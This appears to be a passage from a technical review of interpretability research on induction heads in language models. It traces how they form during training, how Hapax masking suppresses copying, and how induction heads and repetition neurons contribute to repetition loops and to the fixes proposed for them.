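Most of the results so far come from finished models, where a head's scores measure what it does now but not what it did earlier. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can follow individual heads and see whether function-vector heads began as induction heads. It is harder to tell whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn anything more abstract from its context. Şahin and colleagues tested this with Hapax, a training method that removes the reward for copying repeated phrases.

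### Induction heads first, function-vector heads later

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of their seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. Every model trained for 143,000 steps, with about 2.1 million tokens per step. The average prefix-matching score of the top 2% of heads rises sharply at around step 1,000, then levels off or falls slightly. Step 1,000 is about 2 billion tokens into training, close to where Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change in their small models. Function-vector scores start to rise only at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and keep rising until the end of training.

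Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the time induction heads appear, then rises gradually. The models therefore learn something from examples long before their function-vector heads are strong. All of these dates are approximate because the eight checkpoints are far apart.

Many of the heads that ended training as function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores early on, comparable to those of heads that stayed induction heads. These scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the other direction, since the heads that finished as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout.

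### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations and prefer the first, that induction is a stepping stone. A head learns to copy, which gives it a start on the harder job of summarising a task, and the harder job eventually replaces the easier one. This fits both the one-way change and their finding that removing the remaining induction heads has little effect on few-shot accuracy in larger models. They acknowledge that it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high prefix-matching scores. A model could also learn an easy skill before a hard one without needing the first for the second.

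Their second explanation is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. A head's prefix-matching score would then fall because the head divides its attention. For example, a head that once put 0.8 of its attention on the right token might now put 0.4 there and 0.4 elsewhere, and still copy. Yin and Steinhardt object that few-shot accuracy falls even when they remove only function-vector heads without significant induction scores. But that ablation probably also removed some heads that still matched prefixes fairly well.

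I think a better objection is that random tokens contain no task to summarise, so it isn't obvious why a second job of this kind would draw attention away during the test.

Ablating these heads in the finished model would also help distinguish the two explanations. This should damage the model's copying of random tokens if the second is right, and have little effect on it if the first is right.

A third possibility is that a future function-vector head passes through an induction phase only because it has a tendency towards prefix matching from the start, which shows once previous-token information is available. Şahin and colleagues took the output of layer 4 from an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model at step 5,000, when that layer already contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model before any training. The later heads still had random weights, yet the highest prefix-matching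 score among them rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the five strongest prefix matchers at the end of training. The effect is small, but it suggests that some heads have this tendency before training.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Different heads can also fill the same role at different times in training while the overall algorithm persists. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which followed whole circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their tasks included the sentences about indirect objects. The kinds of components that a task needs also appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes.

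One head's score can therefore fall without the model losing the ability to copy, because another head may have taken over. For the same reason, a list of induction heads from one checkpoint may be wrong for a later one.

### Which training texts build induction heads

Induction heads are useful because phrases recur within a document, and the model can predict the second occurrence by copying the first. But not every kind of repetition in the training data helps induction heads form. If the same document appears a hundred times during training, the model can memorise it in its parameters and has less need to copy from earlier in the text.

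In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models on mostly unique text, with a small part repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters did no better than one half its size. Repetition disproportionately damaged copying and weakened the prefix matching of induction heads. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the repeated text uses up capacity that would otherwise support more general mechanisms.

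Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the individual texts that build an induction head. They estimated each text's influence on a head as

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^T H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on text $z$, and $f$ measures how much the head raises the logits of the right tokens in repeated random sequences. The gradients cover only the head's own parameters. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, which the researchers approximate, and it corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

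Training moves the parameters against $\nabla L(z)$, so a text has positive influence if that movement raises $f$. Suppose $H$ is the identity matrix, $\nabla L(z)$ is (−0.2, 0.1) and $\nabla f$ is (0.5, 0.2). The influence is then $-(-0.1 + 0.02) = 0.08$, so training on this text should strengthen the head.

Chen and colleagues studied four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each model, they scored every text from the period in which the induction heads form, about 0.8 to 1.2 million texts. They then retrained the models with roughly the highest-scoring tenth of these texts removed or repeated. Removing them delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had almost no effect.

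The most influential texts include XML, LaTeX, program code, database rows, and apparent nonsense such as "Aczg" repeated many times. Counting repeated phrases isn't enough to find these texts. When the researchers added texts matched to them on repeated two- and three-token sequences, the induction heads strengthened less than with the texts chosen by influence.

The models eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores whether or not their data was changed. Induction heads also kept growing when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the texts during part of this period. The influential texts seem to affect when the heads form more than whether they do, presumably because nearly all text contains some repetition.

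Chen and colleagues also report that in-context learning rises and falls with the induction heads, and call this direct causal evidence of a link. Their version of the token-loss difference compares the 500th token with the average of the first 50, so it doesn't measure few-shot accuracy. Removing highly repetitive texts could also affect other mechanisms that use earlier text, and they acknowledge that hidden causes remain possible.

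### Models that replace the heads they lose

In the 14-million-parameter model, changing the data shifted the prefix-matching scores of nearly all the induction heads in the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped behaving like an induction head, while other heads became stronger. Chen and colleagues present this only as a preliminary observation, but it resembles self-repair, except that the other heads compensate over the course of training rather than within a single forward pass.

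Şahin and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to keep induction heads from forming in a model with 160 million parameters. They reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. Training continued, and the model ended up with about three times as many heads scoring above 0.25 as an ordinary model. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past gradients for those heads, training got stuck and every head's prefix-matching score rose.

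They also tried penalising the attention pattern directly, by adding the average prefix-matching score to the loss. With a penalty based on the training text, the scores fell but the model still copied random tokens. Some heads now attended one position later than a standard induction head would and copied from there. In "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs", such a head would attend from the second "Mrs" to "smiled", where a previous-token head could already have written "preceded by Dursley". A model with low prefix-matching scores may therefore still be able to do induction.

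These failures persuaded Şahin and colleagues to leave the heads alone and remove the incentive to copy.

### The Hapax masking rule

The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that appears only once in a text. Hapax models read the same text as ordinary ones, but some tokens don't count towards the training loss. A token is masked in this way if it and the token before it have already appeared together, in that order, earlier in the context. In symbols, the masked positions are

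$$M = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over all other positions. In the text "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs Dursley left", the rule treats the last three tokens as follows.

| Token | Pair | Seen earlier? | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| second "Mrs" | "and Mrs" | no | yes |
| second "Dursley" | "Mrs Dursley" | yes | no |
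| "left" | "Dursley left" | no | yes |

The second "Mrs" still counts because an induction head couldn't have predicted it from "and".

Hapax training discourages copying as well as removing the reward for it, which matters for interpreting the results. The loss leaves out positions where copying after a single matching token would be right, but it still includes positions where copying would be wrong. At "left", for example, an induction head would promote "smiled", and that mistake would increase the loss.

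Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model with 1 billion parameters each, using Pythia's settings and 41.7 billion tokens. The rule masked 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%, which gives a rough sense of how much ordinary training text an induction head could help predict.

### How much copying Hapax removes

A Hapax model gets feedback on fewer tokens, so it might copy badly just because it has learned less. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps and masked as many positions in each text as for Hapax, but chose them at random. They then gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again and tested whether it predicted the 25th.

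| Model at step 5,000 | Copying accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Random masking made almost no difference, so the effect depends on which tokens are masked. The Hapax model's loss is higher partly because the test includes the tokens that the model never learned to copy.

At the end of training (step 19,900), the Hapax model's copying accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. The gap had been wider at step 5,000, so some ability to copy developed later. A stricter version of Hapax also masks near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This version masks 52.5% of tokens and lowers copying accuracy by 89%.

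Hapax models also did worse on most tasks that require picking a word out of the prompt. Given five words and asked for the first, the ordinary model was right 95.6% of the time and the Hapax model 17.1%. But the two were about equal at picking out the colour from a list of animals, at 48.4% and 49.2%. A model that is bad at repeating sequences can apparently still retrieve some words by their meaning.

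### Induction heads and the early jump in the token-loss difference

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training. Their scores rose suddenly and then declined. In the Hapax model, only one head passed 0.8, and it took about 1,800 steps to form.

The heads that still matched prefixes also copied less. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues suggest that prefix matching survives partly because previous-token heads are useful for other things, and later heads pick up their output. The masking rule may also contribute. At positions that count toward the training loss, the token that followed the current token last time is never the correct next token, so a head that finds and suppresses it would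 lower the loss.

The token-loss difference varied with the induction heads. In two further runs of the ordinary model, it peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, about 3.4 billion tokens into training, and settled at 0.42. This closely matches what Olsson and colleagues saw in their models. In the Hapax models, the difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning these models predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

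Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which neither of the two tokens could be copied. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the Hapax model did at least as well as the ordinary one. This is some evidence against the idea that many other mechanisms formed alongside the induction heads during the phase change, because such mechanisms should also have suddenly improved predictions of uncopyable tokens late in a text relative to early ones. The test would not detect a mechanism that helped equally at both positions.

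### Tasks whose answers need not be copied

The main test of Hapax was few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran each task twice, the second time using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

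| Type of task | Number | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters | 8 | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings | 4 | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge | 11 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English | 8 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level | 3 | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
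| **All** | **34** | **20.6%** | **19.5%** | **15.1%** | **22.1%** |

On the standard prompts, the Hapax model scores only about one point below the ordinary model. The whole deficit comes from the three sentence-level tasks: classifying news stories, judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. Without them, the ordinary model would average about 19% and the Hapax model about 20%. In these three tasks, the answer is a label that usually appears in the examples, so copying helps. The Hapax model's poor result on them fits Crosbie and Shutova's finding that Llama-3-8B depends on its induction heads when taking labels from the prompt.

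When the correct answers are kept out of the examples, the Hapax model leads by seven points, but this comparison favours it. The sentiment task has only two labels, so if the right answer is "positive", every example is labelled "negative". A model that copies labels will nearly always be wrong, and the ordinary model's accuracy falls from 64.6% to 2.7%. Avoiding repetition helps, and the Hapax model's accuracy rises from 17.4% to 36.8%. Some of its lead therefore probably comes from avoiding repeated words rather than from being better at the tasks.

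The cleanest evidence comes from the translation and word-form tasks, where the answer almost never appears in the examples and excluding it changes nothing. The Hapax model does better than the ordinary model on both. It forms the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and the plural 76.6% of the time, against 63.9%. A model apparently doesn't need strong copying to learn these tasks from examples.

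The stricter version of Hapax did worse than the ordinary model overall, with 10.9% on the standard prompts and 12.8% with the answers kept out. It masks over half of all tokens, so it may have learned less, but this version had no random-masking control. It still named capitals about as well as the ordinary model, at 29.1% compared with 29.6%.

### Seeds, size and low accuracy

The main results come from one random seed for each type of model. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs with other seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. Eight or nine heads passed 0.8 in the ordinary models, compared with one or two in the Hapax models. In both kinds of model, accuracy with the answers kept out stayed below 3% until about step 3,000 and then rose, so weakening induction heads didn't delay this kind of learning.

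They also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. On the standard prompts, the Hapax model averaged 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. When the answers were kept out of the examples, they averaged 30.3% and 18.4%. The larger Hapax model still did worse than the ordinary one on sentence-level tasks with standard prompts, scoring 23.2% to its 41.2%. On sentiment, it scored 28.8% when the right label could appear in the examples and 86.7% when it couldn't, which again looks more like avoiding repetition than judging the reviews.

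All of these models are weak by current standards, and both score close to zero on several tasks. The experiments cover only simple tasks with short answers, and harder kinds of in-context learning may depend on copying in ways that can't be seen in models of this size.

### What Hapax means for the stepping-stone explanation

Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing their first explanation by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form. Training the Hapax model comes close to that test. Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads do form in this model, and that ablating them hurts its few-shot accuracy more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Concept induction heads scored about the same in the Hapax model as in the ordinary one.

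Function-vector heads can therefore form without the strong induction heads that ordinary training produces. A weaker form of the explanation is still possible, because Hapax weakened induction heads without eliminating them, and a little prefix matching might be enough for a function-vector head to start forming. Şahin and colleagues don't report whether the function-vector heads in their Hapax model did prefix matching early in training. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so researchers could find out by tracing those heads back through the checkpoints.

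The previous-token heads may matter more. Ablating the top two in the ordinary model brought its few-shot accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax model lost less. In a prompt such as "hot → cold, tall → short", any head that connects an answer with its question needs information about which tokens came before the answer, whether or not the head copies anything. Induction heads and function-vector heads could then both develop using this information, which would explain why so many heads have been both types at some point in training.

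### Giving the model another way to copy

Hapax takes away the reason to copy. Godey and Artzi instead gave their models a separate part built for copying. It sits beside the ordinary output layer and works like an attention head that points at words. At each position, it attends to the model's final vectors at all earlier positions and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. The result is a probability for every token in the context. The model then mixes the two predictions:

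$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

$c$ is how strongly the ordinary output layer favors copying, and $s$ is how strongly the copying part signals against copying because nothing in the context fits. For example, after a second "Mrs", the ordinary layer might give "Dursley" a probability of 0.1 and the copying part might give it 0.9. If $c$ is 0.625 and $s$ is 0.2, then $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the final probability is also 0.5. The models are trained with the usual loss and learn when to copy without any labels for it.

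These models have only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary ones. A single strong head usually does most of their remaining prefix matching. Those with full attention in at least some layers still predict the second copy of a random sequence almost perfectly at every length tested, which the ordinary models do not. So the number of induction heads in a model is a poor guide to how well it copies.

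The copying part probably replaces only the second half of the induction circuit, since it still needs an earlier head to mark that "Dursley" comes after "Mrs". Godey and Artzi don't report how many previous-token heads the models have.

They attribute most of the models' general improvement to training signals rather than to copying itself. An ordinary output layer passes only a small part of the error signal back to the rest of the model, and the copying part provides a path for more of it. When they blocked that path, most of the benefit disappeared. The models also improve on tokens they don't copy, so having fewer induction heads can't be the only relevant difference between the two kinds of model.

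It isn't clear why 4 induction heads remain. The copying part acts only at the end of the model, so it can't supply information that middle layers need, such as the signal about a repeated name in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit. The remaining heads may supply that kind of information. One way to check would be to ablate them on tasks where the model has to use a repetition without copying it.

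## Repetition loops: when copying does not stop

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach their output limit. In one attempt to list the 88 constellations, Google's Gemma 4 E2B got most of the first 47 entries right and then wrote "Volans" for the other 41. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found loops in 7 of the model's 8 attempts at this task with its reasoning mode off. Induction heads are a plausible cause because they make repeated text more likely to continue.

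### How induction could sustain a loop

When a model starts repeating a phrase it has written once, an induction head has one earlier match to copy from. If the model starts a third copy, the head has two matches, and both are followed by the same token. Each further copy adds another match, so the matches together take a growing share of the head's attention.

As an invented example, suppose 40 other tokens come before the phrase. Each matching position scores 3 before the softmax and every other position scores 0. After $n$ complete copies, the matches get this share of the attention:

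$$\frac{n e^3}{n e^3 + 3n + 40}$$

Suppose also that the head adds 8 times this share to the repeated token's logit, and that the token would have a probability of about 5% (log-odds of −3) without the head.

| Copies so far | Attention on matches | Probability of the next token | Probability of another full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 39% | 2% |
| 2 | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| 4 | 61% | 86% | 56% |
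| 8 | 72% | 94% | 78% |

A model doesn't easily fall into a repetition loop, but each copy makes the loop harder to leave. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, it can't leave the loop once the repeated token's probability is above 50%.

Real models do reinforce their own repetition in this way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. The probability of continuing the repetition rose steeply over the first few copies, and in most models it kept rising slowly after that. Even in the model where it ended lowest, the typical token had a probability of about 99.75% after 200 copies. Chen and Wang note that researchers usually attribute this rise to induction heads, but didn't measure any heads themselves.

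### The toxicity account

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case that induction heads cause repetition loops. Wang, Yin and colleagues (not the Wang and colleagues who traced the circuit in GPT-2 small) asked five instruction-tuned models to repeat a word a given number of times, from 2 to 512. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All five overshot, and when the requested number was large enough, they often kept going until they hit the length limit. Common words set off these loops more easily than rare ones, which the models often stopped repeating too early.

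To find the induction heads, the researchers ran each model on random tokens containing a pair that it could copy, then replaced the second token of the pair with a random one. They restored one head's original output at a time and measured how much of the right token's lost logit came back:

$$I_h = \frac{\ell_{\text{restored}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{intact}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

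They call the top 2% of heads by this score induction heads, which is about 16 of the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B. The toxicity ratio at a given step of generation is these heads' share of the total:

$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{induction}} |I_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |I_h|}$$

If the induction heads' scores add up to 1.3 and all the other heads' scores to 0.7, the induction heads' share of the total is 0.65. Wang and colleagues call the heads toxic when the ratio is above this threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rises sharply over 512 tokens of a repetition task but stays fairly low on two question-answering benchmarks. They plot these results without giving the values in the text. Computing the score also requires a correct token to copy, and the main text doesn't explain what that token would be for an ordinary exam question.

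A high ratio in a loop is weak evidence that these heads cause the loop, because the researchers chose them for their effect on copying and a loop consists of copying. The same heads should dominate when a model correctly repeats "apple" three times. The theory also predicts that toxicity makes the model's uncertainty (the entropy of its predictions) collapse. But the proof assumes that one step earlier the model gave every word in its vocabulary the same probability, which would be very unusual in the middle of a text.

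Their intervention is better evidence. At step $t$ of generation, they divide each induction head's output by $\log(t+2)$. With natural logarithms, this leaves about 40% of the output at step 10 and 16% at step 512. With this scaling, Qwen2.5-7B stopped instead of running to the limit when asked for 512 repetitions. Halving the heads' output at every step did not make it stop.

Wang and colleagues write that the model now follows requested counts accurately up to 512, but their results table gives an average of 118.9 repetitions for a request of 512. Dividing by $t$ instead of the logarithm gave 186.7, closer to the target, though they consider the logarithm the better choice. Weakening the heads apparently ends the loop but does not teach the model when to stop.

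The logarithmic version raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 2.21 to 2.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could weaken in-context learning, but they don't report accuracy on tasks that need copying. They also didn't weaken random heads for comparison. Because the scaling depends only on the number of tokens generated, it weakens copying in any long answer, whether or not the model is looping.

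### Neurons that respond to repetition

MLPs may also contribute to repetition loops. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3-1.8B. For each MLP neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with that over the 30 tokens after. They call the neurons with the largest increases repetition neurons. The last layer has the most, and a smaller cluster appears in the middle layers. The strongest ones become more active as the loop continues.

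Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons to zero in 100 new texts per model, starting where each text had begun to repeat. Up to 25% fewer texts looped, or 35% fewer with the best settings, and zeroing random neurons had less effect. Adding 1.0 to the neurons' activations made many texts loop that otherwise didn't. Gemma-2B typically finished its current sentence first and then copied text from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to encourage copying rather than favour particular words. However, activating random neurons also caused many loops, so some loops may start just because the model is in an unusual state.

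Ablation can't precisely measure how much of the repetition each component causes, partly because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated ones. It therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that repetition neurons cause roughly 30% of the problem and leave the other 70% unexplained.

These neurons could be a later step in the same process that induction heads begin. In Gemma-2B, the neurons and induction heads are concentrated in some of the same layers, but in Pythia and Llama their locations don't match well. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* found that removing both from Llama-3.1-8B hurt performance more than removing either alone on three of five few-shot pattern tasks, which it takes as evidence that the heads activate the neurons. But the result would look much the same if the heads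 and neurons contributed separately. Path patching from the heads to the neurons would be a better test.

### Removing the heads as a loop begins

In the same work, the researchers took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had fallen into a loop under greedy decoding, and removed heads or neurons at the point where the repetition began. Removing the top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score, about 31 heads, sharply reduced the number of loops. Removing random heads also reduced the number somewhat, and removing more than 3% of the induction heads brought some of the loops back.

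The table compares this with the drop in performance on the few-shot tasks adapted from Crosbie and Shutova, where each prompt contains ten examples. Recall is the share of patterned inputs, such as X H X H, that the model labels correctly.

| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Effect on loops | Change in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3% of induction heads | sharp drop | −53 to −77 |
| 250 repetition neurons in late layers | up to 40% fewer | −38 to −68 |
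| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | fewer | −1.5 to −7 |

These recall figures overstate the damage, because the model also became better at labelling the random strings. On the alternating letters, recall fell by 77 points for patterned strings and rose by 15 for random ones. Half the strings are of each kind, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points, which is still a large drop. The researchers also saw broken outputs after removing induction heads, so some loops may have ended because the model could no longer write coherent text.

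The middle-layer neurons look like a better target. Removing them lowered translation scores by less than one point, compared with up to about 13 points for the late-layer neurons.

This experiment shows that removing induction heads can stop many loops from taking hold. It doesn't show whether the heads caused the first repetition, because the researchers removed them only after the texts had begun to repeat. To test that, researchers could remove the heads from the start of generation and compare the result with that of removing random heads from the same layers.

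An informal LessWrong project, *Ablating induction heads leads to an increase in local repetition*, found the opposite effect in GPT-2 small. Ablating the top six induction heads raised a measure of repetition by 0.31, while ablating other heads lowered it by 0.02. The effect was largest with about four heads removed, and smaller but still present in GPT-2 medium. The measure counts repeated tokens within short windows, so it can rise when a model overuses common words without entering a loop. Even so, the result makes it harder to argue that weakening induction heads always makes text more varied. A small model that can't use its context well may rely on a few common words.

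### Prompted and unprompted loops

Whether copying starts a loop may depend on the prompt. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arise after ordinary text with loops that the prompt sets up. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a loop 82.5% of the time. The rate was 98.9% for Pythia-70M and 83.1% for Pythia-6.9B, which they tested on fewer sentences.

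For each phrase that the model had repeated, they then made a second prompt containing only that phrase, written twice. These prompts always led to a loop. Each pair of prompts therefore produces the same repeated text, once after ordinary writing and once after the phrase alone.

After ordinary text, Pythia-1.4B gave the repeated phrase a high probability from the first cycle. After the bare phrase, the probability started low and jumped once the context contained two copies. Part of this difference comes from how the prompts were selected, since the ordinary prompts were ones the model had already continued with that phrase.

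Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each head's output favours the next token of the loop over the most likely alternative. Heads 4.4 and 9.9 contributed both after ordinary text and after the bare phrase, but after ordinary text they became fully active only once the phrase had appeared twice. Head 8.12 favoured the loop only after ordinary text, and head 10.2 did so almost entirely after the bare phrase. Most heads contributed a little after ordinary text, whereas after the bare phrase a few heads accounted for most of the preference for the loop and others favoured the alternative.

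This is consistent with the model first repeating a phrase for some other reason, and copying taking over once there is something to copy. However, Mahaut and Franzon didn't ablate any of these heads or report their prefix-matching scores. Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions, so the two processes may be less separate in small models.

Another test would be to count loops in the Hapax models, whose training discourages copying. If copying sustains loops but does not start them, these models should still repeat a phrase once or twice, but stop more often than ordinary models do.

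### What sampling and training data explain

A model's tendency to copy becomes an endless loop only if the sampling method allows it. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 90%, and chooses only among those. If the repeated token alone reaches the threshold, it is always chosen. In the invented example, each token has a probability of 94% after eight copies, so top-p sampling at 90% would raise the chance of another full copy from 78% to 100%.

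Chen and Wang call such a position locked. With a threshold of 0.9, 71% to 100% of their repeated passages were locked throughout the last ten copies, depending on the model, but none were locked when there was no threshold. They also had two models generate JSON, tables and other structured text, and counted how many of 360 outputs looped until the length limit.

| Sampling method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
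|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no threshold | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no threshold | 24 | 0 |

A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so a model can stay in a loop for thousands of tokens without being strictly locked. Llama's count falls from 54 to zero even though the heads are the same in every row. At temperature 1, however, Llama produced fewer of the items the prompts asked for.

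Developers can also penalise repetition directly, but this interferes with useful copying, just as removing heads does. DRY, a popular method, penalises any token that would extend an exact match with earlier text. When users asked for verbatim repetition, DRY cut the success rate from above 90% to about 10%. It also lowered accuracy on maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, since derivations often reuse the same expressions. Chen and Wang's alternative penalises a continuation according to how often it has already occurred. With this method, maths accuracy returned to normal, and only 1 of 1,800 structured outputs across five models looped until it reached the length limit. But on a stricter copying test, the two models tested succeeded 76 and 62 times out of 160, compared with 126 and 120 without a penalty.

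Training data may explain why models learn to loop. Mahaut and Franzon cite earlier findings that training corpora contain a lot of repetitive text, which rewards a model for continuing a repetition. Such text is different from whole documents repeated during training, which weaken induction heads. This explanation is compatible with one based on induction heads, since repetitive text could teach the heads to sustain loops.

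### Loops in reasoning models

Loops have more chance to develop when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models on high-school maths contest problems. All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers under greedy decoding, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on barely looped. Most models also looped more on harder problems.

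The difficulty of a problem seems to affect how these loops begin. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes loops of numbers from loops of whole statements. Number loops are about equally common in all kinds of models, but statement loops are much more common in reasoning models. Before a loop starts, the model usually writes a burst of sentences reconsidering its work, and its internal activations shift in a way that can help predict the loop. An induction head could help the model repeat a statement, but it wouldn't explain why the model got stuck on the problem.

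Lazaridis and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI edited the weights of four Gemma 4 models to reduce loops. They changed two MLP neurons in the smallest model, three in the next and 1,062 in the largest. In the fourth, a mixture-of-experts model, they switched off three experts. On new prompts and random seeds, the number of loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384, with no statistically detectable loss on general benchmarks. For the mixture-of-experts model, and for the smallest model in reasoning mode, random edits of the same size worked about as well.

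The edits don't identify a circuit for loops. When the researchers repeated their search on six other looping texts per model, the layer with the strongest effect was never the one they had originally chosen. When allowed longer outputs, the two larger models also began to fail in another way, endlessly rechecking a fact they couldn't recall.

*LoopGuard* (2026) acts closer to the attention heads, by changing the stored keys and values of earlier tokens while the model is writing. But no published experiment seems to have weakened identified induction heads in a reasoning model. Such an experiment would need to count loops and check whether the model can still copy numbers and expressions correctly from one step of a solution to the next.
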